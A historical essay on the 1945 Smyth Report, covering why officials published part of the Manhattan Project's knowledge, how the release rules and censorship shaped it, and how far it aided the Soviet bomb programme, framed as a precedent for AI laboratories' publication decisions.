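# The 1945 Smyth Report as a Precedent for Publishing Part of a Dangerous Technology

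## What the Smyth Report was and why it was published

The Smyth Report is the official account of the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist at Princeton University, wrote it in 1944 and 1945 for General Leslie Groves, the army officer who directed the project. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. The War Department gave the report to the press on 11 August, for use in the next day's newspapers. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, writes in *The Smyth Report* (2017) that he knows of no other case in which a government released a concise history of a secret weapon within days of first using it.

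In the Smyth Report, officials published a chosen part of dangerous technical knowledge and deliberately withheld the rest. Laboratories that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar choices about their own findings. Whether the 1945 decision can guide them depends a good deal on why officials made it, and not all of the officials had the same aims.

### The book and its editions

The Pentagon printed about 1,000 copies of the first version by lithography, and Groves kept them locked in his Washington office until the release. Smyth and Groves had meant to call it "Atomic Bombs", but Groves thought the phrase too sensitive for the printers, so the covers were printed without a title. Staff were supposed to stamp it on in red at the last moment, but in the rush almost nobody did. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes finding a rare stamped copy in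 the Library of Congress. The long subtitle, which begins "A General Account of the Development of Methods", became the title by default, and people came to call the document the Smyth Report.

Princeton University Press published the bookshop edition in September as *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. McGraw-Hill had found the manuscript dull and asked for a rewrite, which Smyth refused because the censors would have had to review it again. The book stayed on the *New York Times* best-seller list from October 1945 to January 1946, and Princeton eventually sold almost 127,000 copies. Smyth took no royalties and, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, lost a little money on the book because he paid the $2 copyright fee himself so that anyone could reprint the text in full.

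*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (Smyth, 1945) has thirteen chapters. Most cover the project's administration, plutonium production and uranium separation. Only the twelfth is about the bomb itself, and Smyth warned at the start of it that security prevented him from discussing much that was important.

### The physics

A neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus by striking it. This splitting, called fission, releases a large amount of energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes more than one further fission on average, the reaction multiplies within a tiny fraction of a second, producing the explosive chain reaction the bomb depends on. The chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, because too many neutrons escape through the surface of a smaller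 piece.

Natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb because more than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, and only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which fissions readily. The two are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses but nearly identical chemistry, so engineers have to separate them by their small difference in mass. The Manhattan Project did this on an industrial scale at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One plant pumped a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster, and another bent beams of charged uranium atoms in magnetic fields.

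Plutonium offered a way to avoid the separation problem. A nuclear reactor, which the project's scientists called a pile, sustains a controlled chain reaction in uranium. Some of the uranium-238 inside it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium also fissions readily, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from the used fuel. The project built its production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State.

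The last problem was bringing the bomb's material together into a critical mass before the reaction blew it apart. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium-235 into another along a gun barrel. That was too slow for the project's plutonium, so the designers at Los Alamos, New Mexico, surrounded a plutonium core with explosives that crushed it from all sides. The Nagasaki bomb used this method, which they called implosion. Wellerstein points out that the published report contains nothing about implosion.

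### Three arguments for publishing

Smyth made the public case for publication in his preface, dated 1 July 1945, before the first bomb test. He wrote that responsibility for the nation's policy "rests on its citizens", who can carry it out wisely "only if they are informed". He wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain to everyone else what atomic bombs might do, because he did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics. In the report's closing pages, quoted on the University of Utah library's Open Book blog, he wrote that the questions the bomb raised were "not technical questions; they are political and social questions". Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of the project, held the same view, which Wellerstein calls the "scientists' argument".

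Smyth later thought that events had borne out the reasons for publishing the report. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, a 1962 essay for the International Atomic Energy Agency, he recalled the American dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, which Congress settled by creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He found it hard to see how that debate could have taken place if the public had had less information. He was judging his own work, and he acknowledged that the drama of the central facts probably had much to do with how much of the rest people absorbed.

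The same essay contains the fullest statement of another argument, that rivals would soon learn the outline anyway. By 1940, Smyth wrote, scientists around the world knew that neutrons cause fission in uranium, that a chain reaction might follow and that uranium-235 is the more fissionable isotope. They understood the principles of every separation process the project later used, and some already expected plutonium to form. They did not know whether all this could yield a practical weapon until the bombing of Hiroshima. Smyth called this "the great disclosure", and in his view any large industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually build a bomb after it. The remaining questions were how much sooner other countries might succeed with the report in hand and how much that would matter, which depended on a political judgement about their attitude to the United States.

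If this argument is right, publishing does little harm, but that is not in itself a reason to publish. Smyth also did not set it out in full until seventeen years later, when he knew that the Soviet Union had the bomb and that spies had worked inside the project. In 1945 the idea influenced the report mainly through the release rules, the written criteria for what Smyth could include, which allowed facts that competent scientists already knew or could work out.

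Groves's third argument was that publishing an official account would help protect secrets. Wellerstein estimates that about 500,000 people worked on the project. Once the war ended, they would go home and reporters would question them. Groves feared that, without a clear rule about what they could discuss, many small leaks would add up to the loss of the secrets that mattered. The official account would provide that rule, since workers could discuss anything described in it and had to treat everything else as secret.

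In the foreword, as reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Smyth Report*, Groves told readers that the volume contained all the pertinent scientific information that the government could safely release, and that they should not ask project workers for more. Anyone "disclosing or securing additional information" without authorization faced "severe penalties under the Espionage Act", so the threat applied to people who asked for information as well as those who gave it. Smyth's preface, which comes next, however, says that democracy depends on informed citizens.

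Wellerstein considers the two texts compatible. He thinks the report served both openness and secrecy, and that the officials behind it were right to treat these as parts of one policy. He develops the point in *Restricted Data*, his history of nuclear secrecy. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) quotes the book's remark that "disclosure could be a form of control as well". By releasing some information, a government can emphasize the importance of withholding the rest.

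Earlier in the war, Groves had tried to ban all local press coverage of the Hanford site. He found that reporters who were told nothing dug up a good deal for themselves, while those given even a very limited official story tended to file it and move on. He applied similar reasoning to the scientists. When he and Conant read Smyth's drafts, they asked for more names because, according to Wellerstein, Groves worried that people who felt cheated of credit would seek it after the war and give away secrets in the process.

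Smyth believed that the report's limits on what could be disclosed held, though there is no way to test what would have happened without it. One episode suggests that the limits had some force even over people who had never worked on the bomb. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had spent the war on radar and sonar, held seminars to reconstruct the physics behind the report and in 1946 submitted a book based on their notes. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the physicists were persuaded to drop their discussion of implosion, according to a family recollection in Princeton Alumni Weekly. The report did not satisfy the project's own people for long. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US Department of Energy, records that scientists pressed for more freedom and contractors for the release of their wartime work, and that by early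 November 1945 Groves had asked Richard Tolman, his scientific adviser, to draft a general declassification policy. Groves cleared the resulting proposal with President Truman in early March 1946. The report continued to set the limits on disclosure until the first formal declassification guides came out by the end of that month, more than seven months after its publication.

### From proposal to release

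Several people thought of a public report at about the same time. Smyth remembered discussing it in the autumn of 1943 at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, the branch of the project that designed reactors, first with its director, Arthur Compton, and then with Conant. Bush and Conant corresponded about the idea in March 1944, the month Smyth was asked to write the report. Groves sent a formal letter in April, and the Military Policy Committee, the project's governing body, approved both the report and its author in May. These steps did not commit anyone to publication, and Smyth wrote the report without knowing whether it would be made public.

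That September Bush and Conant took the proposal to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. They wrote in a letter that once the bomb had been used it would be "essential" to inform the public, preferably through "a rather detailed history" that gave the main scientific facts and credited individual scientists (quoted in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*). The history became part of a larger publicity programme. Arthur Page, a vice-president of the telephone company AT&T, wrote the statement that President Truman would issue after the first bombing. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter on loan to the project, prepared articles that other newspapers could copy freely.

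Stimson had to decide in the summer of 1945 whether to publish the report. His diary for 1 August, in the transcript published by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, describes a draft of about two hundred pages, too long for him to read in the time he had. He went over an outline with Groves and two of his assistants, Harvey Bundy and George Harrison. The purpose, as he understood it, was to "backfire reckless statements by independent scientists" once the bomb became public. He wrote that all of them would have much preferred to publish nothing if they could have been sure of preventing such statements. But they could not control the scientists, and Groves, "a very conservative man", had concluded that a careful official statement was "the lesser evil". Stimson admitted that Groves's support influenced him heavily, and put the matter off until the next day.

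The entry is the best evidence of the responsible man's motives, and it does not mention informed citizenship. Groves may have been keener on release than Stimson's phrase implies, since Wellerstein writes that he favoured it all along.

On 2 August Stimson held a two-hour meeting at which Conant, Groves and Tolman spoke for the Manhattan Project and tried to reassure him that the report would give the Soviet Union nothing vital. Roger Makins of the British Embassy and James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and head of the British scientific mission, also attended, because Britain was a partner in the project and Groves needed its consent. Chadwick had not yet read the manuscript and could not understand why the Americans wanted to publish such a report, and he became alarmed when he did read it.

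Groves and Conant then met Chadwick, and he gave way. In a letter that Groves later printed in his memoirs, Chadwick wrote that the special nature and organization of the project called for special treatment, and that such an account might well be needed to keep "the really essential facts" secret. Groves's argument had persuaded him, rather than Smyth's. It is less clear how freely he came to this view. Wellerstein writes that the British relented under pressure, and Chadwick would probably have sent much the same polite letter to the dominant partner in the alliance whether or not he had been pressured.

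Truman made the final decision after returning from the Potsdam conference. On the morning of 9 August, Stimson, Bush, Conant, Groves and several others met him at the White House and put the case for and against release. Bush recalled in his memoirs, twenty-five years later, that Truman stared at the ceiling, said "I regret that I have to make decisions such as this", and after a pause told them to release the report. Truman wrote in his diary, transcribed by the Truman Library (1945), that he ordered publication for Sunday "because so many fake scientists were telling crazy tales about it".

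He may have had a particular tale in mind. On 8 August the *New York Times* had published a claim by a scientist once connected with the project, who said Hiroshima would stay radioactive for 70 years. The claim was wrong, and Groves moved quickly to suppress it. When journalists received their copies of the report on 11 August, they also received a few added sentences explaining that most of the radioactivity would not have settled on the ground because the bombs had exploded high in the air.

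## How officials decided what could be printed

Smyth and his reviewers had cut much of the first drafts by the time Truman approved the report. Smyth had planned to write the full history without regard to secrecy, have the project's leaders check it, and remove the secret parts once somebody had decided what they were. But he started censoring himself while he was still drafting. In February 1945 he sent a draft chapter on Los Alamos to the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and explained that he had left out nearly all the numerical values of physical constants because they would add little and might force "a complete revision before publication".

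Groves and Conant read the drafts that spring and found them too technical for general readers. Smyth passed on their decisions to Oppenheimer in a letter of 6 April, which Wellerstein quotes. Smyth had to remove all discussion of ordnance, the engineering of the weapon itself. He could keep the nuclear physics and describe the problem of assembling a bomb, but not the solutions the laboratory had tried. Groves also wanted to exclude the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because the average scientist could not obtain the materials and would find this work extremely difficult without them. Smyth was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied", but he expected to lose the metallurgy of plutonium and at least some of the chemistry.

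Groves protected the work that outsiders were least able to repeat. A rival would gain most from learning those results, since any good university could measure much of the nuclear physics for itself.

### The release rules

Six weeks later Groves sent Smyth written rules in a letter dated 21 May. Arvin Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* credits Tolman and Smyth with drafting them and Conant with approving them, but Groves told a Senate committee in 1946 that he had drawn them up himself in consultation with Bush, Conant, Tolman and others. Stimson's diary entry for 1 August, in the JF Ptak Science Books transcript, records that he "went over those rules".

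The rules consist of six criteria in three pairs. Smyth could include a fact if:

- it was important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or it had true scientific interest and was likely to help American scientists; *and*
- competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, combined with the knowledge that the project had succeeded overall; *or*
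- it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it in a year or less in a well-equipped college laboratory. The group could number 15, of whom no more than five could be senior.

The last criterion is the independent-discovery test.

The "and" and "or" between the pairs of criteria make the rules ambiguous. The more natural reading is that a fact had to be worth printing and also had to meet one of two conditions: outsiders knew it or could deduce it, or it was harmless or easy to discover. Wellerstein summarizes the rules in much the same way. Quist reads them as requiring at least one criterion from every pair, but the wording he reproduces, from Vincent Jones's official Army history, has an "or" before the last pair.

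The published text supports this looser reading. In his chapter on Los Alamos, Smyth records that the bottom pole piece of the magnet for a cyclotron, a particle accelerator brought from Harvard, was laid on 14 April 1943. Nobody outside the project could have known or deduced that date. The looser reading allows it because it was harmless, but Quist's reading would have excluded it, along with much of the administrative history.

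### What the rules conceded

The deducibility criterion presupposes that outside scientists know the project worked, a fact Smyth later called "the great disclosure". Groves sent the letter containing the criterion about two months before the first bomb test, so the drafters were anticipating success. A physicist who failed to separate uranium-235 in 1940 had to consider that a bomb might be impossible, but after Hiroshima the same physicist could attribute the failure to the method and try another.

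Groves agreed. In October 1945 testimony that Quist quotes, he told a House committee that the "big secret" was one "we could not keep quiet", and that the Americans had spent almost $2 billion and about three years without knowing whether the bomb would go off. Harold Urey, who had directed research on gaseous diffusion, told senators that any foreign country could now "move with confidence", whereas the Americans had pursued many lines of research and discarded many of them.

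The officials assumed a rival could reason from the knowledge that a bomb worked, so they gave up trying to protect whatever followed from it. It is hard to say how much that was. Success proved that at least one route to a bomb worked, but not which one. The people judging what an outsider might guess had also spent years with the answers, which may have made those answers seem more obvious than they were.

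Wellerstein notes that a revision changed "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced". He calls such changes very slight, but the earlier phrase allows publication of anything a clever scientist might work out, while the later one allows only what rivals would work out anyway. The revision was made as late as 31 July, when the text was already final, so it probably removed little from the report.

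Leo Szilard, a physicist from the Chicago laboratory, told the House committee that using the bomb had disclosed half of the scientific secrets and that the Smyth Report had disclosed half of the rest. His fractions were not measurements, and Wellerstein writes that he used this line mainly to criticize Groves. But if Szilard was even roughly right, the reviewers had overestimated what outsiders could deduce without the report.

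The independent-discovery test limits how much each published fact can help a rival. If 15 scientists could find something in a year, publishing it saves a rival at most 15 person-years of work, which is little to a government with a large weapons programme. Because the test specifies a college laboratory, it also excludes findings that require a factory or a supply of plutonium. Judging by the dates and wording, the test looks like a more exact version of the criterion that had puzzled Smyth in April.

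The weakness of the test is that it applies to one fact at a time, and the rules set no limit on the total time a report could save. Suppose a report contains twenty facts that each pass. A large programme could investigate all twenty at once, so publication would still save it less than a year, but the savings would add up if each discovery depended on the one before.

### Three facts put through the rules

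The results here are inferences from the wording of the rules, except that Smyth's letter records the decision to exclude ordnance.

Basic fission physics easily qualifies for publication. Nobody could understand the project without it, and scientists around the world had known the essentials since 1940. University laboratories had made many of the discoveries, so the physics would qualify even on Quist's strict reading.

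The rules are harder to apply to the fact that several methods of separating uranium worked. Smyth gave gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation a chapter each. Outside scientists knew the principles, but not that the Manhattan Project had made more than one method work on an industrial scale. That fact plainly bore on making bombs, and no college laboratory could have established it in a year, because that required building a plant. It could qualify for release only as something that scientists could guess from the project's success, and they could not have guessed it with much confidence. Quist's reading of the rules would have excluded it. The looser reading would have allowed it if the reviewers interpreted "guessed" generously.

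Officials may also have had a reason outside the written rules. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, argues in a letter to Princeton Alumni Weekly that they thought they could not keep basic information about such big industrial projects secret. He does not cite a document for this, but it would explain why they published an outline of the separation programme but were much stricter about its details. Wellerstein points out that the chapter on gaseous diffusion contains no hint of how to make the porous barriers, and that methods for making them are still largely classified. Smyth mentioned the corrosion caused by the uranium gas only briefly and left out the remedy, coating the equipment in nickel, though a good chemist might have guessed it.

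On the looser reading, the idea of implosion, as distinct from a working design, might have qualified as something outsiders could guess. Seth Neddermeyer, a Los Alamos physicist, proposed it at the laboratory's opening conference in April 1943, so a competent scientist who understood the problem could think of it. The Pennsylvania physicists also discussed it in their 1946 manuscript, though it is not clear how they arrived at it.

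A working design could not be released under any reading of the criteria. Oppenheimer's reply to Smyth, which Wellerstein prints, describes early experiments with "misleadingly hopeful looking results" and a fresh start after the mathematician John von Neumann took up the problem in the autumn of 1943. The work had overriding priority from late that year, but the laboratory had only recently mastered the fundamentals when Oppenheimer wrote in April 1945. Fifteen people in a college laboratory could not have done this in a year. The reviewers did not need the six criteria to withhold the design, because Groves and Conant had already ruled out publishing the ordnance work.

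### The review of the drafts

After Smyth revised the manuscript, Groves gave it to Tolman. Tolman and two assistants, the physicists Paul Fine and William Shurcliff, had to edit and censor it at the same time. They finished in July. Couriers then took copies to the project's leaders and waited to carry them back with written comments. Some of these readers had a few days and others only hours, and many simply signed a statement that they were satisfied. Colonel Kenneth Nichols commanded the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project. He sent a detailed reply, but much of it concerned who received credit. He also wanted the report to state that the Army had no responsibility for it beyond asking Smyth to write it, but Groves did not add that statement.

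OSTI writes that Groves, Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and others personally reviewed the report to ensure that it contained nothing that would help anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon. That overstates the rules, which allowed useful facts that competent scientists could work out for themselves. By contrast, *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter from the second volume of Quist's study, describes some of the contents as very helpful to other nations and explains that the project's leaders thought the benefits of release outweighed the harm.

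The speed of the final review is another reason for doubt. Oppenheimer's comments in April had been mostly historical corrections, many to passages that the censors later removed. After the first version was out, Groves had a sentence on reactor poisoning deleted from the Princeton edition.

### How the cuts changed the story

The published report was mostly about physics. In a 2008 Princeton dissertation, which Wellerstein describes as the first serious study of the report's history, Rebecca Press Schwartz argues that this emphasis distorted the public's idea of the bomb. She attributes it both to the censors, who considered basic physics safer to release than chemistry or engineering, and to Smyth, a physicist with his own sense of which science was interesting. Later histories adopted the same emphasis, which made the bomb look like the achievement of a few physicists. Chemists and metallurgists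 sent Smyth angry letters about this for years.

That picture is misleading. In August 1944, the physics divisions at Los Alamos had about 20 per cent of the personnel, chemistry had 22 per cent, and engineering and ordnance had 28 per cent. These figures are only a rough measure of each discipline's share of the work, because many divisions mixed disciplines, and they leave out the enormous chemical and engineering work at Hanford and Oak Ridge.

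Wellerstein accepts the argument but thinks readers of the dissertation have underrated the physicists' professional self-interest. Physicists started the project, dominated its leadership, and saw fission as central to it. A physicist writing without a censor might have told a similar story, so it is hard to say how much of the public's impression comes from the censorship. The historian Jimena Canales has suggested another motive, that officials played down chemistry so that people would not associate the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein has found nothing in the archives to support this, and the Japanese reports of radiation sickness that alarmed Groves came after the Smyth Report was published.

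Princeton Alumni Weekly calls the report a misinformation campaign, which is a stronger claim than follows from Schwartz's two causes. Von Hippel objects in his letter that the report's information was accurate. He is right about the individual statements, and Smyth warned in his preface that secrecy had affected the general emphasis as well as the details. But a reader of the diffusion chapter could not tell where the gaps were or how much work had gone into filling them.

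### The Tolman Committee

Groves wanted a general declassification policy after the war, and on 2 November 1945 he appointed the committee under Tolman that produced it. Its seven members, all scientists, included Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Urey. They first met on 13 and 14 November and reported on the 17th. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed weapons documents under the system they designed, described their work in *Physics Today* in 1950.

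The committee replaced the release rules with a weighing of reasons for and against release. The reasons for release were advances in science and technology, including military nuclear technology. The committee also favoured releasing facts that outsiders already substantially knew or could readily obtain by "theory or minor experimentation", which is much less effort than a year's work by 15 people. It weighed these against damage to military security, to the American position in international discussions and to the government's patents.

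The members considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the grounds for release but decided it was not a proper criterion. Quist gives no reason for the decision. One likely reason is that the phrase describes how well the owner guards a fact, whereas the other criteria concern how easily someone else could find it. Under the proposed criterion, an official could justify releasing almost anything by predicting a leak. The Atomic Energy Commission was similarly strict in March 1947, when it instructed its staff that publication abroad after 30 March 1946 did not by itself justify declassifying certain topics.

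The committee then sorted the project's knowledge into three classes. It recommended immediately releasing basic science with little direct application to weapons and nearly all the medical research. Weapon designs, production figures and stockpiles would stay secret until the threat of atomic warfare had really diminished. The middle class was information that was valuable to science or industry but also bore directly on weapons, such as the theory and operation of the production plants. Its release date would depend on how likely war seemed.

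When the committee applied this scheme to uranium, plutonium and other sensitive materials, it nearly reversed the April cuts. According to Manley, it put most of these materials' chemistry and metallurgy in the class for immediate release and held back most of their nuclear characteristics. Groves had excluded work that outsiders lacked the materials to repeat, while the committee also weighed how useful the knowledge could be to science and industry. The physics in the Smyth Report had passed because scientists already knew it or could work it out, which was not true of every measurement the project had made.

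The committee also advised against circulating its complete list of topics, because the list gave an overall picture of the project, a danger the release rules did not address. It recommended that each reviewer receive only the relevant part.

The members did not believe that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security "in any long term". They accepted that close control was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought that it "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on. They offered no evidence for this forecast. Manley attributes their view to their wartime work, when they were under terrific pressure to fill gaps in prewar science. As scientists, they also had a professional interest in publication, though they did not ask to release weapon designs. In August 1946, the four senior reviewers who applied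 the policy, including Manley, told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two did not serve the national welfare.

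## Whether the report helped the Soviet bomb project

Soviet scientists and engineers certainly used the Smyth Report. It is harder to say how much it added to what they already knew, because Soviet spies had been collecting secrets from the British and American programmes since 1941. Nobody has shown how much time the report saved them, and the figures writers usually quote are estimates of what the Soviet Union gained from spying.

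### How Soviet scientists used it

A Russian translation had been typeset by mid-November 1945, about three months after the American release. The State Railway Transportation Publishing House published it on 30 January 1946 in about 30,000 copies, many of which went to people working on the Soviet bomb. It also reached readers outside the project. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalls in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had the book for two nights in a prison camp and later lectured on it to his cellmates in a Moscow prison. One cellmate, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, knew nothing of the bomb but could fill in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten. Historians treat Solzhenitsyn's stories with caution. If this one is true, it is a small example of how much a competent scientist could work out from an outline.

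In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), a history of the American atomic monopoly, the Princeton historian of science Michael Gordin writes that the Soviets used the report as a guide to methods of separating isotopes, as "a checklist of problems that needed to be solved", and as a primer for the thousands of engineers and workers drafted into the project (quoted in Guive Assadi, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*). David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet project, found several occasions on which Soviet scientists met an obstacle and consulted the report to see how the Americans had dealt with it.

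Training may have been the report's more important use, because managers could give any new engineer a published book but not the stolen documents. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not reveal where his information came from. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway says that Kurchatov shared some of it with Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb, and that many other scientists believed a second group was working on the same problems. The project was also growing fast. Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000, though about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it.

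### The deleted sentence

The clearest evidence that Soviet readers studied the report closely concerns reactor poisoning. When uranium nuclei split in a reactor, the fragments stay in the fuel, and some absorb neutrons that would otherwise help sustain the chain reaction. If enough of these fragments build up, the reactor slows down or stops. The Manhattan Project's scientists had studied the fragments in advance but could not predict how strong the effect would be, and it worried them when they started the first production reactor at Hanford.

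Although Groves thought the subject a borderline secret, Smyth wrote in the August edition that an unforeseen poisoning effect "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles". Groves had the sentence removed from the Princeton edition, which appeared in September. The Russian translators gave the Princeton edition as their main source, and their text shows signs that they used it. But the Russian book includes the deleted sentence, so they must also have had another edition.

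Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, noticed this when he reviewed the translation in September 1948. He concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had "screened the Smyth Report in great detail" and that the poisoning problem was certainly no longer secret. He also thought it very unlikely that Soviet readers had missed the other passages that American officials hoped they would overlook.

The philosopher Toby Ord goes further in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), writing that the difference between the editions alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. This is plausible, since a reader who notices that a later edition omits a sentence can infer that the censors regretted publishing it. Gordin, quoted in Shepherd Express's review of his book, makes the general point that "knowing that you are not supposed to know something" is often as valuable as knowing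 what it is.

But the Russian text proves only that somebody compared the editions closely. A careful translator could have restored the missing sentence without drawing any conclusion from its absence. The censors were also inconsistent. A reader who later compared several copies found the sentence in the 1945 British edition and in a 1947 US Government Printing Office reprint.

It is also unclear how useful the warning was to a reactor designer, since it identifies neither the fission fragment responsible nor a remedy. It might have spared Soviet engineers some surprise and part of the search for a cause, but we cannot tell from the Russian text whether they acted on it. Holloway says that they had to shut down their first production reactor for a year, but he does not say whether poisoning was among the problems.

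### Overview and detail

Groves and his critics disagreed about what kind of knowledge saves a rival the most time. Overview information covers which approaches work, at what scale and in what order. Detail information covers the designs, quantities, materials and procedures needed to carry them out. Groves guarded the details but thought the overview was not worth protecting, because a rival could easily learn it from newspapers.

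Groves's forecasts of a Soviet bomb help to explain this. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects three from the autumn of 1945. In September Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and, with a major effort, five for the industrial problems. In October he told a House committee that another country would need between 5 and 20 years. In November he told the Senate that a programme in complete secrecy would probably take 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20. He had a low opinion of Soviet engineering. He also knew, as few others did, that a trust under his control had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. If factories and uranium were the hard parts, a description of the methods that had worked would not help a rival much.

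Leo Szilard thought the report's description was exactly what a rival needed. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a symposium on Gordin's book, quotes him as saying that the report "clearly indicates the road" other nations would have to travel. Without the report, a country would have to explore several routes, some of them dead ends, and might have to build plants as well as do experiments. Ord calculates that Oak Ridge, where the Americans separated uranium, took about 60 per cent of the project's budget, and plutonium production at Hanford about 20 per cent. A rival that knew which route was cheaper could therefore save industrial effort, which Groves expected it to run short of.

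Some officials later agreed with the critics. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the publication "a serious breach of security". Dwight Eisenhower said in late 1952, as president-elect, that the report had given away too much, including the exact locations of the plants that produced the bomb's materials. The complaint about locations differs from Szilard's, because a plant's location is more useful for bombing it or spying on it than for building another.

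Gordin, quoted by Assadi, concludes that "in the context of the late 1940s" the critics were "more right than wrong". Stalin decided to copy the American path as closely as possible because he thought it the fastest and most reliable, so an official account of that path was clearly useful. Gordin credits Groves with recognising that uranium, heavy industry and logistics would slow the Soviets more than physics would. But Groves wrongly assumed normal circumstances. Stalin was prepared to direct an impoverished country's whole economy towards the bomb and to take industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe.

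The overview probably saved the Soviet Union less than it could have. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every path to a bomb, so it did not use its knowledge of the American programme to avoid the expensive ones. Knowing which methods had worked for the Americans also did not reveal which worked best. The Americans had abandoned the centrifuge, which separates isotopes by spinning them, for other methods. After the war, small teams in both countries made centrifuges work, and Ord puts their efficiency at about 50 times that of the other methods.

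Bertrand Goldschmidt, who helped to found the French nuclear weapons programme, agreed with the critics about the report's value but thought that the Americans had been wise, on balance, to release it. He called its contents "invaluable for any country launching into atomic work", because nothing matters more in a wide field of research than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed, even if only in principle. But he thought that saying nothing about the new weapon would have left the public eager for information and led to leaks, much as Chadwick had come to believe in 1945. His judgement that publication was wise is harder to check than his account of what a newcomer would find useful, because it depends on a comparison with leaks that never happened.

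### What the spies had already supplied

Ord is the main dissenter from the view that the report gave much help to the Soviet Union. He judges that it was "of relatively little use to the Soviets" because they already knew much of what was in it, and it mainly confirmed espionage reports that were sometimes unreliable.

The record of spying supports his view. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. By the spring of 1943 Kurchatov had learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium suitable for a bomb. An unidentified physicist had also supplied 237 abstracts and summaries of American research on isotope separation, reactor design, plutonium and the chemistry of uranium. Smyth's chapters cover largely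 the same subjects. One Soviet estimate after the war put the total material from spies at 10,000 typed pages.

Soviet physicists also didn't need the Smyth Report to learn the basic science. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) describes a strong school of nuclear research before the war, with the first cyclotron in Europe. In an unpublished 1941 paper, Khariton and the theorist Yakov Zeldovich calculated that a bomb would need only 10 kilograms of material.

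Spies also supplied the details that Smyth's reviewers had cut from the report. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. Assadi notes that Moscow received the design from two different spies, which reassured Soviet leaders that it was not an FBI trick. Schweber and Wellerstein think the most valuable information from the Los Alamos physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall was the warning that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fizzle.

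Even so, confirmation was useful to leaders as suspicious as the Soviets. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who took over the project in late 1944, had at first feared that the material from Britain was a trap. Schweber and Wellerstein describe how the Soviets later set up entirely separate teams to check stolen data. The Smyth Report provided another kind of check, because thousands of American scientists had read it and could have pointed out a false statement, although this did not help with anything Smyth had left out.

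Schweber and Wellerstein consider the report more useful to the Soviets than Ord does. They write that the Soviets learned from it the "scope and general direction" that a successful programme would require. The disagreement may stem partly from how the report presented its information. Spies sent thousands of pages about parts of the Manhattan Project, but Smyth put the parts in order and showed how large each one was. A few months later, the Tolman Committee saw a similar danger in its own complete list of topics.

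As Assadi points out, Gordin's verdict has to be read with the spying in mind, because neither Groves nor his critics knew how much there had been. Where spies had already supplied the overview, the report repeated it. But the Soviets could also fill some of Smyth's gaps with stolen details, which made his outline more useful than Groves had intended. The critics may have been right about the Soviet Union partly because spies had already taken the secrets Groves was guarding.

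### Why nobody can say how much time it saved

The bombing of Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb was feasible, which Smyth called "the great disclosure". To explain why this mattered to governments, Ord compares them to bidders in an auction where the losers also pay. Before Hiroshima, a government could commit enormous resources, fall short and get nothing.

The news of Hiroshima had an immediate effect in Moscow. In May, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee and made the bomb the state's highest priority. The Smyth Report had been public for only eight days and the Russian translation was months away, so the report probably had little to do with the decision.

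From then on Soviet scientists had proof of feasibility, Smyth's outline and a growing collection of stolen documents. Their recollections don't reliably show which of these they were using. Kurchatov had a great reputation for scientific intuition, but Holloway says that what seemed like intuition often came from intelligence reports. Barton Bernstein, a historian at Stanford, wrote for the 2011 symposium that how far the report sped up the Soviet bomb "still seems rather unclear", because so much about the project remained unknown.

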